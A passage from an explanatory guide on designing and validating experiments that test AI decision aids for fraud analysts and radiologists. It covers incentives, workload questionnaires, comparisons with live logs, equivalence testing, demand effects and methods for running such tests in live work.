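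However, analysts don't lose 300 dollars of salary when they miss a fraud, so their incentives may differ from the merchant's. If managers count every error equally, or mainly notice complaints from blocked customers, a bonus based on the merchant's losses will encourage decisions that analysts don't make at work. A designer who wants to forecast live behaviour should copy how the employer judges analysts. A bonus based on the merchant's losses instead tests what analysts could achieve if they pursued the employer's financial interest.

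Escalation also needs a price, because analysts could otherwise avoid every deduction by escalating. A senior analyst's wages are too low a price. At 42 dollars an hour, for example, a ten-minute investigation costs 7 dollars, which would make it worth escalating any 100-dollar purchase with a fraud risk between about 2% and 91%. In the 2022 experiment, analysts escalated no more than 5.9% of transactions in any arm. At work, senior analysts have limited time, so each escalation delays another investigation. The designer can reproduce this by limiting escalations per session, based on the live logs.

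The pay scheme also affects speed. Analysts paid by the hour with a bonus for good decisions have no reason to hurry, while a flat fee for finishing a batch rewards rushing. Replaying a queue with the normal target avoids both problems, as long as undecided cases lower the bonus, just as expired cases hurt the employer in live work.

If purchases differ in value, the deductions should too. One missed laptop could then wipe out the whole bonus, so a few price bands may work better. The scheme should be identical in every arm, and analysts should learn their total only at the end, because they could use a running total to work out which decisions were wrong. The designer can also add money for good results instead of deducting it for bad ones. Loss-averse participants may take deductions more seriously, but Kaur and colleagues warn that heavy penalties can discourage people from taking part.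 They also recommend piloting the amounts and asking participants afterwards whether the pay seemed fair and motivated them. A short test before the first case can show whether analysts understand the scheme.

### Pay, effort and dropout in a long study

Pay can also keep people in a study that lasts for weeks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory with or without help from language models. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol. They could leave and still be paid for the time they had spent.

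Attendance averaged 37 of the 39 sessions, and 128 people, 64 in each arm, met the requirement of attending at least 35. The other 25, split almost equally between the arms, left early or missed too many sessions. The researchers counted them as non-completers but kept them in the main analysis, in their assigned arms. Participants in the two arms gave similar ratings of their effort and frustration throughout. These ratings make it less likely that one group tried harder, although people may not judge their own effort accurately.

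If analysts who find an AI aid irritating leave halfway through a study, those who remain will make the aid look better than it is. Researchers should therefore report dropout for each arm of the study and include in the analysis the cases that people decided before leaving. A completion bonus encourages people to stay but does not make any single decision matter more, so it cannot replace a bonus linked to errors.

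### What a reminder can do

Amarasinghe and colleagues recommended reminding analysts to treat the cases like any others and pursue the usual targets. This reminder is easy to give and can correct a misunderstanding. If analysts feel obliged to read every explanation, the instructions can make clear that they may use or ignore anything on the screen.

A reminder cannot reproduce the pressure of a backlog, a customer or a manager, or correct changes in behaviour that people don't notice in themselves. For example, the fraud analysts who apparently took extra care over the explanations said they had worked as usual. Analysts may even take the reminder as a hint that the researchers want fast decisions, and hurry more than usual.

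The phrase "your usual target" is also ambiguous when managers change the goal by client and season. One participant might think of an ordinary week and another of Black Friday. If the arms run one after another over several weeks, participants could bring a manager's new priority from their day job into the later arms, and its effect could be mistaken for an effect of the aid.

The instructions should therefore state the target. For the invented team, they might read: "Treat these as live cases for this merchant in an ordinary October week. Aim to decide 40 an hour. A missed fraud counts almost four times as much as a blocked sale of the same value. Use as much or as little of the screen as you need." The sentence about errors should be included only if managers weight errors this way when they judge analysts, or if the bonus is calculated this way. If the employer will also use the aid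 during the holiday rush, the researchers can give other analysts the holiday target and report their results separately.

A target can greatly affect decisions. Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues had radiologists read the same 200 cases more than once, and in later sessions limited them to recalling 15% and then 10% of the cases.

| Limit on recalls | Cancers caught (median) | Healthy women recalled (median) |
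|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 19% |
| 15% | 65% | 8% |
| 10% | 55% | 5% |

The medians give a d-prime of 1.7 or 1.8 in every session, so the limits seem to have made the radiologists stricter about which cases they recalled without making them worse at recognising cancer. The researchers reported that the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.84 to 0.75. But radiologists rated their confidence only for cases they recalled, and with so few ratings the area shrinks largely because they recalled fewer cases. The limits always came in the same order, so practice or memory of the images could also have affected the results.

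The 10% recall limit was much harsher in this set than it would be in a clinic. It allowed 20 recalls for 20 cancers, so a radiologist could catch every cancer only by recalling no healthy women. In live screening, the same limit would leave at least nine in ten recalls for healthy women, even after every cancer was recalled. Designers of enriched sets should therefore not reuse a live target for the share of cases recalled or declined. They can more safely reuse a target for cases per hour, provided the cases take about as long to review as live ones.

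Instructions can restore some accountability if they describe something that will actually happen. For example, they could say that a senior analyst will review ten decisions with each participant after the session. Participants in every arm of the experiment should get the same review. Before agreeing to take part, participants should also know whether their manager will see their individual results. If the researchers promise confidentiality, analysts can refuse or withdraw more freely, but they will also feel less of the pressure they face at work.

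## Checking whether participants worked as they do on the job

Matching the live pace, case mix and incentives makes ordinary behaviour more likely, but an experimenter still has to check whether participants behaved as they do at work. Interviews are most useful after a pilot, while there is still time to change the procedure. Participants can fill in a workload questionnaire at the end of each session, and once they have made a few hundred decisions, the experimenter can compare their work with the live logs. Heart monitors are worth using only when stress itself matters to the question. The experimenter should ask participants what they thought the study was about after their last session but before any final interview, because the interview would reveal the purpose.

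### Interviews

After the 2022 fraud experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues held informal discussions with the three analysts on four topics:

- how they approached the experiment and saw their role in it
- what they thought they were trying to optimise
- how the explanations affected their decisions
- how they would design better explanations.

Only the first topic directly concerns realism, and it is so broad that an analyst could answer it fully with "the way I would for a client." None of the four covers how the sessions differed from a normal shift. One analyst mentioned the lighter workload anyway, but a reader can't tell whether the other two disagreed or didn't think of it.

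The three analysts' statement that they treated the cases like real work is weak evidence. They knew what was being tested and could guess which answer the researchers would like. They also worked for the organisation that had partnered with the researchers, and nobody is really anonymous in a group of three. Even an honest analyst may not notice that they are reading a page more thoroughly than usual. The three were the organisation's whole team of fraud analysts, but their agreement is little evidence about analysts elsewhere. Even if they had been a random sample, three out of three would be compatible with as few as 29% of all analysts giving the same answer.

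Analysts find it harder to answer questions about particular cases with a general assurance that they worked as usual. The interviewer can pick four cases from each analyst's session: a very quick decision, a slow one, an escalation and one in which the analyst went against the score. The analyst describes what they did on each before the interviewer compares the account with the log. If the analyst remembers checking the card history but, according to the log, never opened it, the interviewer should be cautious about the rest of the account.

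The guide below doesn't use the word "realistic" or suggest answers. Someone who did not build the aid should ask every participant all of the questions.

| Neutral question | Leading version to avoid |
|---|---|
| Take me through the session from start to finish. | Did you treat the cases as you would at work? |
| What did you look at first in this case, and what next? | Did you check the address? |
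| How did you know when to stop looking and decide? | Did you have enough time? |
| What did you do with the score or explanation here, if anything? | Was the explanation helpful? |
| When a case like this comes up on a shift, what do you usually do? | Would you have done the same at work? |
| What was quicker, slower or about the same as on your last shift? | Was it less stressful than your normal work? |
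| What happens at work after a decision like this? What did you expect to happen here? | Did it bother you that the decisions weren't real? |

Interviews are good for finding misunderstandings and oddities the researchers had not thought of. They don't reliably show how much behaviour changed, because participants reconstruct their reasons afterwards and describe the procedure they believe in, which may not be the one they followed.

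### Workload questionnaires

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, is a widely used workload questionnaire. People rate six things on scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how hurried they felt), effort, frustration and performance. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a higher number means more load on every scale.

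In the original version, people also go through all 15 pairs of the six scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight:

NASA-TLX score = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

Many researchers skip the pairs and take the plain average of the six ratings.

A rating of 40 for temporal demand means little by itself, because another analyst may rate the same time pressure as 70. If the same analysts also fill in the questionnaire at work, the researchers can subtract each person's live rating from their study rating, which removes much of this difference. The two ratings should follow similar stretches of work, such as two hours on an ordinary weekday and a two-hour study session. Ratings from a busy shift also show how much the demands of the study differ from those of the job at its hardest.

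Here are invented average ratings for the fraud team:

| Scale | Live work | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 75 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 10 |
| Temporal demand | 75 | 40 |
| Performance | 35 | 40 |
| Effort | 60 | 75 |
| Frustration | 50 | 40 |
| Average | 48 | 47 |

The averages almost match, but analysts felt far less hurried in the study and put more thought into the cases. A designer who looked only at the total would miss this difference, which one of the real fraud analysts described.

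Ratings can also match for the wrong reason. An analyst may feel hurried because a screen is unfamiliar, even though few cases are waiting. They may also judge the session against what they expect of an experiment. At work, an analyst who hopes for more staff has a reason to exaggerate their workload. Researchers therefore need to read ratings of temporal demand alongside the number of cases decided and the time spent on each.

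### How far self-reports match behaviour

People's opinions of an AI aid can mislead evaluators. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had online participants judge from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended answers, 75% of which were correct. For half of the meals, it explained its answer with a list of the ingredients it had recognised, and for the other half with four photographs of similar meals.

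Of the 65 people who saw both explanations, 65% said they trusted the AI with the ingredient lists more, and 63% preferred it. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the lists (p = 0.01). When the AI was right, the explanations made no significant difference. A team that chose the more popular explanation would therefore have chosen the one that helped people correct fewer of the AI's mistakes. The participants were lay people judging meals, not professionals, and each saw only about three mistakes with each explanation, but the researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

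Preferences also changed with the task. A separate group of 183 people predicted the AI's answers instead of judging the meals themselves, and 62% preferred the photographs. Eight of 11 people who judged meals in person while thinking aloud also preferred the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made these participants study the explanations more closely than people who work in silence. The group was small and consisted mainly of graduate students, so their preference may have other causes. The result is still a good reason to let analysts work undisturbed during a session and ask about their cases afterwards.

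The fraud analysts' ratings also changed without a matching change in their decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that when explanations listed random or irrelevant features, analysts rated the quality of the information well below that of the transaction data alone, though the screen still contained all of that data and the score. They were also less confident than with real explanations. The analysts could evidently recognise a bad explanation, yet they escalated fewer cases in these arms than in any others, when doubts about the information should have led them to escalate more.

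Ratings are reasonable evidence of what people think of an aid, which may matter to an employer. But to support a claim that participants behaved normally, researchers need records of what the participants did.

### Comparing decisions with the live logs

As in the pilot, the experimenter should compare the logs with decisions that analysts made in similar cases on their current screen. Four kinds of record are useful.

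**Handling times.** The median is the obvious figure to compare, but it can match while the rest of the distribution does not. Suppose the invented fraud team produces these times:

| Time spent on a case | Live work | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 seconds | 18% | 4% |
| 20 to 54 seconds | 32% | 46% |
| 55 to 119 seconds | 40% | 40% |
| 2 minutes or more | 10% | 10% |

Both at work and in the study, the median decision time is about 55 seconds and one case in ten takes at least two minutes. However, analysts decide almost one case in five in under 20 seconds at work, and hardly ever do so in the study. This matters for an AI aid because quick decisions leave no time to check it. Suppose analysts follow a wrong score 80% of the time when they decide in under 20 seconds and 40% of the time otherwise, and that wrong scores are equally common in quick and slow cases. They would then follow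 47% of wrong scores at work and 42% in the study. The study would understate how often analysts follow wrong scores by more than 5 percentage points, even though its median decision time matched the one at work.

Experimenters can compare click logs from the study and from live work to check whether analysts look up more data in the study. They could also compare the clicks with what analysts report. Amarasinghe and colleagues asked analysts after each decision which pieces of data they had used, and Martin and colleagues collected ratings of importance. If an analyst calls the card history essential but opens it in only half of live cases, the rating describes an ideal procedure. If the same analyst opens it in nearly every study case, they are probably following that ideal because someone is watching.

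This check can miss unread fields, because analysts do not necessarily read every field that is open. If a screen shows everything at once, there may be no clicks to count. Hiding fields behind buttons would produce a log but would also change the job.

Approval and escalation rates are easy to extract, and a shift in them suggests that analysts have changed their decision criterion. In the 2022 fraud experiment, analysts approved 81% of transactions with the score alone and about 86% in the two placebo arms, which were run last. The fraud rate was meant to be the same throughout, and the placebo explanations contained nothing that should make a purchase look safer. Chance could account for most of the difference, but analysts may also have become more lenient over the weeks of the experiment. Live approval rates for the same weeks would help show whether they also became more lenient at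 work.

If analysts already have a model's score at work, the experimenter can compare how closely their decisions follow it in the experiment and on the job. Martin and colleagues calculated the chance that a transaction the analysts called fraudulent had a higher score than one they did not. It was between 0.70 and 0.73 in the three arms with real explanations, where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means the score separated the two groups perfectly. A clearly higher figure in live work would suggest that busy analysts rely on the score more. Analysts and models also agree because the same suspicious address influences both, so the comparison needs a baseline from cases that analysts decided without seeing the score.

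Logs show changes in behaviour that participants don't notice or don't mention. It is harder to tell from logs why the behaviour changed, so the interviewer should have them to hand. Comparing study logs with live logs can also mislead if the cases differ. For example, a study with harder cases and more relaxed analysts could match the live escalation rate by accident.

### When a difference is small enough

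Finding no significant difference between two settings doesn't show that they match, though researchers often conclude that it does. Almost any study will pass this test if it includes few enough decisions. Suppose the fraud team's experimenter switches from a batch of cases to a replayed queue, hoping to bring back the quick decisions. In a short trial, analysts decide 7 of 60 cases (12%) in under 20 seconds, which is not significantly different from the 18% in live work (p = 0.2). But the 90% interval for the study's share runs from 6% to 20%, so analysts might still make quick decisions only a third as often as at work.

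Equivalence testing assumes that the settings differ until the data show that they match. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin. Both tests pass at the 5% level when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

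The margin should depend on the decision that the study informs. In the example above, each one-point change in the percentage of quick decisions changes the share of wrong scores that analysts follow by 0.4 points. If the employer can tolerate a 2-point error in the share of wrong scores followed, the margin for quick decisions is 5 points either way.

| Decisions in the study | Quick decisions | Difference from live 18% (90% interval) | Significant difference? | Match within 5 points? |
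|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12% | −12 to +2 points | No | Not shown |
| 1,600 | 15.5% | −4 to −1 points | Yes (p = 0.01) | Yes |

The larger study shows a statistically significant difference from live work, but the two are still close enough. The smaller study is inconclusive. If the true shares were identical, the team would need about 500 decisions for an 80% chance of showing a match. At 40 cases an hour, that is between 12 and 13 hours of work. Decisions by the same analyst tend to be alike, so the team would need more than 500.

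If the equivalence margin is wide enough, any difference between the experiment and live work will fall within it. The researchers should therefore write down the margin and their reason for choosing it before they look at the results. They should do this for each measure that matters, because analysts could make the same share of quick decisions as they do on the job and still escalate differently.

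### Heart rate and other signs of stress

Most comparisons of stress in real and simulated work come from medicine and aviation, where people practise emergencies on mannequins and in flight simulators. Researchers measure heart rate or heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, which tends to fall under stress.

*Heart rate responses in critical care trainees during airway intubation* (Ji, Langley and colleagues, 2023) used wristbands to measure the heart rates of doctors at a Melbourne hospital who were learning to put breathing tubes into patients. Eighteen of them provided data from a total of 191 real procedures and from one simulated emergency each. When they inserted the tube, their heart rate rose by a median of 16.0% with real patients and 25.7% in the simulation. The researchers called the two responses comparable because the p-value for the difference was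 0.054.

Equivalence testing prevents this mistake. The rise was more than 50% larger in the simulation, and the difference only just missed statistical significance. When comparing each doctor's results in the two settings, the researchers also excluded one person with an extreme rise in the simulation. With that person included, 13 doctors reacted more strongly in the simulation, four reacted more strongly at work and one showed no difference (sign test, p = 0.049). The reaction may have been stronger in the simulation because the simulated procedure was an emergency, while the researchers expected most of the real ones to be planned.

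Averages can also hide a difference in timing. *Simulation fails to replicate stress in trainees performing a technical procedure* (Baker, Bhalla and colleagues, 2017) followed eight trainee anaesthetists through the same kind of procedure in an operating theatre and on a mannequin, with matching clothes, equipment and staff. Averaged over the whole procedure, a ratio calculated from heart rate variability, which rises with stress, did not differ significantly between the settings. But in theatre it rose from 3.0 at rest to 7.7 as the trainee inserted the tube, while in the simulation it started higher and hardly changed. The trainees were apparently nervous about the simulation as a whole rather than about its most dangerous step.

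The trainees also reported their own stress less accurately in the simulation. In theatre, six of the eight correctly named the step at which their body had shown the most stress, but only one did so in the simulation.

Participants can rate a simulation as realistic and still respond to it differently from real work. *Psychophysiological fidelity* (Peek, Moore and Arnold, 2023) compared how 12 clinicians who care for newborn babies responded to 51 real emergency calls and 10 simulated ones. The clinicians rated the simulations as realistic, but felt less able to cope with their demands than with those of real calls. Their ratings of ability to cope minus their ratings of demand averaged 1.0 after simulations and 3.3 after real calls (p = 0.002). Heart rate variability fell by similar amounts in both settings, but 20 minutes later it had recovered further after the simulations.

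Peek and colleagues suggest that having an instructor present made the simulations more threatening, even though nobody was assessing performance. The feedback that followed may have helped participants to recover. The figures are rough because there were only 10 simulations and the same people contributed several events. *Too stressed to think*, a review of stress in medical simulation, describes a study of 148 medical students with a similar finding. Their stress rose because they were in a simulation, regardless of how difficult the task was.

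The answer also depends on the measure used. In the doctoral thesis *Stress levels during emergency care*, heart rate, blood pressure and two substances in saliva all rose during real emergencies, but only heart rate and one of the substances rose in simulated ones. The measures correlated poorly with one another. Doleman, Blackwell and colleagues (2016), in *Anaesthetists stress is induced by patient ASA grade*, found that anaesthetists' own ratings of stress correlated at 0.60 with heart rate variability but only 0.30 with heart rate. Among military pilots, according to the review *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not differ significantly between real and simulated combat missions, but real flights caused larger changes in heart rate variability and more anxiety than matched simulations. Another review, *Detecting and Predicting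 Pilot Mental Workload Using Heart Rate Variability*, warns that heat and strong acceleration also affect the heart in a real cockpit, so even a clear difference between real and simulated flight may have little to do with mental workload or stress.

None of these people was deciding case after case at a desk. A fraud analyst's stress probably builds slowly with the backlog, and coffee or a walk to the printer could easily change heart rate as much as that stress does. Heart rates at work and in the study could also match for different reasons, such as a long queue at work and a researcher watching in the study. For most analyst experiments, the temporal demand rating and the logs are more worthwhile. If an experimenter uses heart monitors, each analyst should wear one during several live shifts as well as in the study, and the analysis should compare busy and quiet periods within each setting.

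### What participants think the study is about

To judge how far demand characteristics affected a study, the experimenter needs to know what participants thought the researchers wanted. It is best to start with an open question:

1. What do you think this study was trying to find out?
2. When did you start to think so?
3. Did you think the researchers were hoping for a particular result? If so, which?
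4. Did that affect anything you did?

People who don't know which arm a participant was in should then sort the answers into correct guesses, wrong guesses and "don't know" responses. Wrong guesses also matter, because an analyst who believes the study is testing the speed of fraud review may hurry in every arm.

Participants' answers about the purpose of the study are easy to misread. Some work out the purpose only when they hear the question. Others hide what they guessed because admitting it might spoil the study, and the researcher does not want to lose their data either. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance". Comparing participants who guessed the purpose with those who did not is also risky, because those who guessed may simply be more attentive analysts.

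A more direct approach is to give participants a hint on purpose and see how far they follow it. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) did this online with about 19,000 people and 11 standard economics tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or doing a dull job for pay. Some participants read that the researchers expected people given their instructions to do more than they normally would, and others read the same with "less". These weak hints moved behaviour by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. A stronger hint, which told participants they would be doing the researchers "a favor" by doing more, or less, than normal, moved it by 0.6.

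The true behaviour should lie between the results of the two hints, under two assumptions. Participants must tend to go along with a hint instead of defying it, which de Quidt and colleagues found to be the case on average. The deliberate hints must also be stronger than whatever participants would have picked up from the study without them. To find the range for the difference between two arms, the researchers combine the opposite extremes:

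Lowest effect = result with aid after "less" hint − result without aid after "more" hint

Highest effect = result with aid after "more" hint − result without aid after "less" hint

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether explanations really slow analysts down, and tells some of them to expect more time per case and others less. The results, in seconds per case, are invented:

| | "Less time" hint | No hint | "More time" hint |
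|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 46 | 47 | 48 |
| Score and explanation | 50 | 52 | 55 |

The measured slowdown from explanations was 5 seconds. Allowing for participants' wish to please, it is between 2 seconds (50 − 48) and 9 seconds (55 − 46), before adding chance error. Explanations slow people down across this whole range, but by an uncertain amount.

de Quidt and colleagues conclude that typical demand effects are probably modest. Modest effects may still matter in analyst experiments, where the differences of interest are often small too. The forecast handling times of the invented fraud team, for example, have a standard deviation of about 44 seconds. A shift of 0.13 standard deviations would then be about 6 seconds, as much as the score saved analysts of their own time in the 2022 fraud experiment. The online tasks varied a good deal, with almost no response to weak hints in unpaid work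 and 0.29 standard deviations in a game of trust, so nobody should carry the average over to fraud review as a correction. An analyst whose manager has publicly backed the aid may feel something closer to the strong hint.

Three analysts are too few to provide these bounds, because each of the six cells in the table needs its own participants. Someone who receives opposite hints in turn will see through both. An employer with a large team, or with trainees who do similar work, could test the hints in a side experiment. A small study can instead give the same hint in every arm, so that participants at least hold the same belief about what the researchers want. In a task where people worked for pay, giving everyone the same hint changed the estimated effect of the pay by less than 10%, although the method requires further assumptions about how people respond.

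### Which results support which claim

The table assumes that the researchers set their margins in advance and compared live work with the arm that uses the analysts' current screen.

| Pattern of results | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Analysts say they worked as usual, and there is no other evidence | They understood the task and meant to follow their normal procedure |
| Analysts call the study realistic, but their handling times or decisions differ from live work | The screen and cases look right; the behaviour does not match |
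| Accounts of particular cases agree with the log | Their descriptions of how they used the aid are credible |
| Temporal demand matches live work, but analysts decide fewer cases an hour | They felt hurried for some other reason, such as an unfamiliar screen |
| Median handling time matches, but quick decisions are too rare | The average pace is right; the study probably understates unchecked use of the aid |
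| No measure differs significantly, but the intervals extend beyond the margins | None yet; the study needs more decisions |
| Handling times, fields opened and decision rates all fall within the margins | Analysts worked much as usual with their current tools, and it is reasonable to assume the same of the arms with the new aid |
| Behaviour matches, but heart rate or anxiety differs | The study can inform decisions about speed and choices, but not about stress |
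| Heart rate matches, but behaviour differs | The study is about as arousing as the job, possibly for other reasons; it is not a realistic test of decisions |
| Most participants guess the purpose, and the range from the hints excludes zero | The aid has an effect in the direction measured, but its size is uncertain |
| Most participants guess the purpose, and the range includes zero | None about the aid; the wish to please could explain the whole effect |

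## Comparing a study with live work and running it there

Researchers can use logs to show that analysts behave much the same in a study as at work, but the cases in the two settings differ. In breast screening, they can make a closer comparison by having radiologists judge again, in a test, mammograms they have already judged in the clinic. If too much doubt remains about whether the study resembles live work, researchers can run the experiment in live work.

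### Rereading the same mammograms

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists rate two sets of mammograms mixed together, both enriched with cancers. Each radiologist had read one set in the clinic, and none of them had read the other. The researchers compared the radiologists' recall recommendations with the original ones. On average, performance was significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035) and varied less between radiologists (p < 0.01).

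Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found a small difference in the other direction. For each of ten expert readers from the New South Wales screening programme, they built a set of 200 past examinations that the reader had reported in the clinic. Each set was meant to contain 10 cancers the reader had caught, 10 the reader had missed but colleagues had found, 20 false alarms and 160 healthy women correctly cleared.

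Five of the readers judged their sets twice more, once at their usual workstation and once in a laboratory that copied it. The sessions were at least four months apart, and the order varied between readers. The other five worked in the laboratory without the women's earlier mammograms. Nobody had a time limit or knew what the sets contained.

The researchers measured agreement between readings with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W. For two readings, W is 0.5 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rank the cases identically, so 2W − 1 is roughly their rank correlation.

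| Readings compared | W | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic report and test at usual workstation | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Clinic report and laboratory test | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Clinic report and laboratory test without earlier images | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Two identical laboratory tests, five other readers | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Soh and colleagues call the first two values acceptable, although the correlations look low. Experts who read the same set twice in the same laboratory did not agree with themselves much better, so most of the disagreement between clinic and test is probably ordinary inconsistency.

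The room itself seems to have mattered little. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 562 readings of standard test sets by 335 Australian radiologists, some at workshops and some at their workplaces, and found no significant difference in overall performance. However, radiologists who attend workshops may differ from those who don't. An experimenter with a limited budget can therefore worry less about copying the office than about supplying the information analysts normally have. The evidence on earlier images is weaker than the table suggests, though, because different readers worked with and without them.

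Accuracy was slightly higher in the tests than in the clinic. Soh and colleagues measured it for each breast, using a figure of merit similar to the area under the ROC curve. The median was higher in every test condition than in the clinic. Four of the 15 individual comparisons showed a statistically significant change, and all four were increases. The readers also caught more cancers in the tests, but that difference was not significant.

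### How the choice of cases can create a difference

Part of the improvement came from how the sets were put together. If a set contains 10 cancers that the reader caught in clinical work and 10 that the reader missed, the reader's clinical detection rate on that set is 50%, however good the reader is. (Five sets had fewer missed cancers than planned, so their clinical rates were somewhat higher.) Some of the misses will have been bad luck, such as a moment's inattention, and the reader will probably catch those cancers the second time.

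Suppose that in the test a reader catches 85% of the cancers they caught before and 40% of those they missed. Detection is then 62.5%, and regression to the mean makes the reader seem to have improved by 12.5 points without any change in skill or effort. The same effect should have reduced false alarms, because the sets also contained more past false alarms than usual. False alarms hardly changed, so the readers may have been somewhat more willing to recall women in the test.

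Selection can also make a test look worse than live work. If researchers choose mainly cancers that a radiologist caught in the clinic, the clinical detection rate for that set is near 100%, and the laboratory rate can hardly exceed it. The comparison by Gur and colleagues therefore depends partly on how many of the cancers in each set the clinic had caught. Soh and colleagues point out that the radiologists in that study had computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious places on a mammogram, in the clinic but not in the laboratory. Its absence may also have widened the gap between clinical and laboratory results.

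Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, tested 83 American radiologists on sets of about 110 mammograms. The radiologists caught 72% to 83% of the cancers, depending on the set, and the clinics had caught 73% to 83% of the same ones. On the test, the radiologists wrongly recalled 31% to 38% of healthy women, compared with 38% to 53% in the clinics. Other radiologists had made 80% of the original decisions. The sets were also unusually hard, and in everyday practice the participants wrongly recalled only about 9% of healthy women. Because the sets included so many of the clinics' false alarms, regression to the mean could explain much of the drop in wrongful recalls on the test.

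The selection problem can easily become much worse in a fraud experiment. If all the frauds in a test set come from payments that cardholders disputed, the analysts' live detection rate on them is zero, and any fraud caught in the study will look like an improvement. Sampling from every case that reached analysts, including blocked payments, avoids this. Otherwise, the experimenter can compare two new readings and leave out the original decisions.

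Test sets also rank individuals poorly. In the study by Miglioretti and colleagues, the correlation between a radiologist's detection rate in the test and in practice was 0.46 for sets with 15 cancers that were harder to see, and close to zero for sets with 30. Chance explains some of the weak correlation, because the radiologists averaged only 26 cancers each in three years of practice, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on a typical detection rate.

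The laboratory effect can therefore go in either direction. In one comparison radiologists did better at work, in another they did slightly better in the test, and in the hospital study by Evans and colleagues they missed fewer cancers in the laboratory. These studies measured overall performance, and none of them tested whether an AI aid has the same effect in both settings. An experiment in live work can directly measure the aid's effect there.

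### Ways to test in live work

| Method | What it measures | Risk to real decisions | Consent | Shared queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases | Detection and false alarms on cases with known answers | Lost time; a planted case may set off a real phone call | Analysts agree that some cases will be planted | Slightly longer for everyone |
| Silent mode | The model's accuracy on live cases | Almost none while the output is hidden | Analysts should know if researchers compare their decisions with the model's | Unaffected |
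| Staggered introduction | Effect on whole teams over weeks or months | A harmful aid reaches more teams at each step | Teams know the schedule | Little interference if teams have separate queues |
| Randomisation by case | Effect on single decisions | Half the cases at any time | Analysts agree to lose the aid on some cases | Hides changes in waiting time |
| Randomisation by analyst | Effect on a person, including learning | Everything that the aided analysts decide | Analysts may want to change groups | Faster analysts relieve the others |
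| Randomisation by shift | Effect on the team, including its backlog | A whole shift at once | The whole team has to accept the plan | Backlog passes to the next shift |

### Seeded cases

Airports plant test cases in live work every day. In threat image projection, software superimposes fictional weapons on X-ray images of real luggage. According to *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?*, this improves the detection of real weapons and lets supervisors monitor performance. Using the same method, an experimenter could compare how many planted cases analysts catch with and without an AI aid.

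The same article reports a survey on using fictional patients in the same way. Of 153 radiologists and others in the field who answered, 31% thought it a good idea and 44% did not. Their objections were largely practical:

| Obstacle | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| Time away from clinical work | 89% |
| Confusion when a radiologist tries to report an abnormal result | 84% |
| Fear of liability in court | 72% |
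| Fear of disciplinary action | 67% |
| Distraction from wondering which patients are real | 63% |
| Feeling upset or patronised | 58% |

Only 10% of those invited replied, and most were academics, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. But each objection has an equivalent in fraud review. If an analyst escalates a planted purchase, a senior analyst might call a customer who bought nothing that day. The system must intercept every decision on a planted case before it reaches a customer or a bank, and senior analysts need a way to check whether a case is real. Promising not to use the results for discipline would address another objection, but it would also rule out the kind of monitoring airports do.

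Seeded cases are especially useful for measuring wrongly blocked purchases, which a merchant seldom discovers. The experimenter can plant old purchases that went through without a dispute and count how many of them the analysts decline. The AI aid must score every seeded case with the current model, and that model must not have been trained on the case, or the aid will look more accurate than it is.

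The invented fraud team would receive about 4,200 cases in a 35-hour week with its new model. Planting 84 frauds a week, or 2% of that caseload, would take about an hour and a half of the team's time and raise the fraud rate from 20% to 21.6%. A test with 390 planted frauds in each arm would last nine or ten weeks. In a queue with 1% fraud, the same 84 cases would nearly triple the fraud rate, so the team would have to plant far fewer.

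### Silent mode

In silent mode, the model scores live cases, but the analysts who decide them don't see the scores. The employer learns whether the model works on current data, how often it would raise an alert, and where its output differs from the analysts' decisions. A silent trial is a sensible first step because errors in the model can't affect those decisions.

However, running the model hidden doesn't measure what analysts would do with its scores. Suppose analysts decide 1,000 cases and miss 100 frauds. The hidden model gave high scores to 60 of those frauds, so the aid could prevent at most 60 misses, but it also gave high scores to 80 legitimate purchases that analysts rightly approved. If analysts acted on half the correct warnings and a quarter of the wrong ones, they would catch 30 more frauds and block 20 more legitimate purchases. The model might also have given low scores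 to some frauds that analysts caught, and seeing those scores could have led analysts to approve them.

Hiding the model's output raises an ethical problem when the model detects something serious. If it gives a high score to a scan that the radiologist has just passed as normal, someone has to decide whether to tell the clinic. The researchers should settle this before the study starts. They could have an independent radiologist review strong disagreements within a few days. This would protect patients while still keeping the output from the person making the first decision.

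### Staggered introduction

Many employers introduce an aid everywhere at once and compare results before and after. That comparison includes anything else that changed, such as the season. If the employer has several teams, it can choose at random which team starts first and compare teams in the same month. These invented handling times, in seconds per case, show the difference:

| Team | October | November | December |
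|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 56 (aid) | 53 (aid) |
| B | 66 | 60 | 53 (aid) |
| C | 66 | 60 | 57 |

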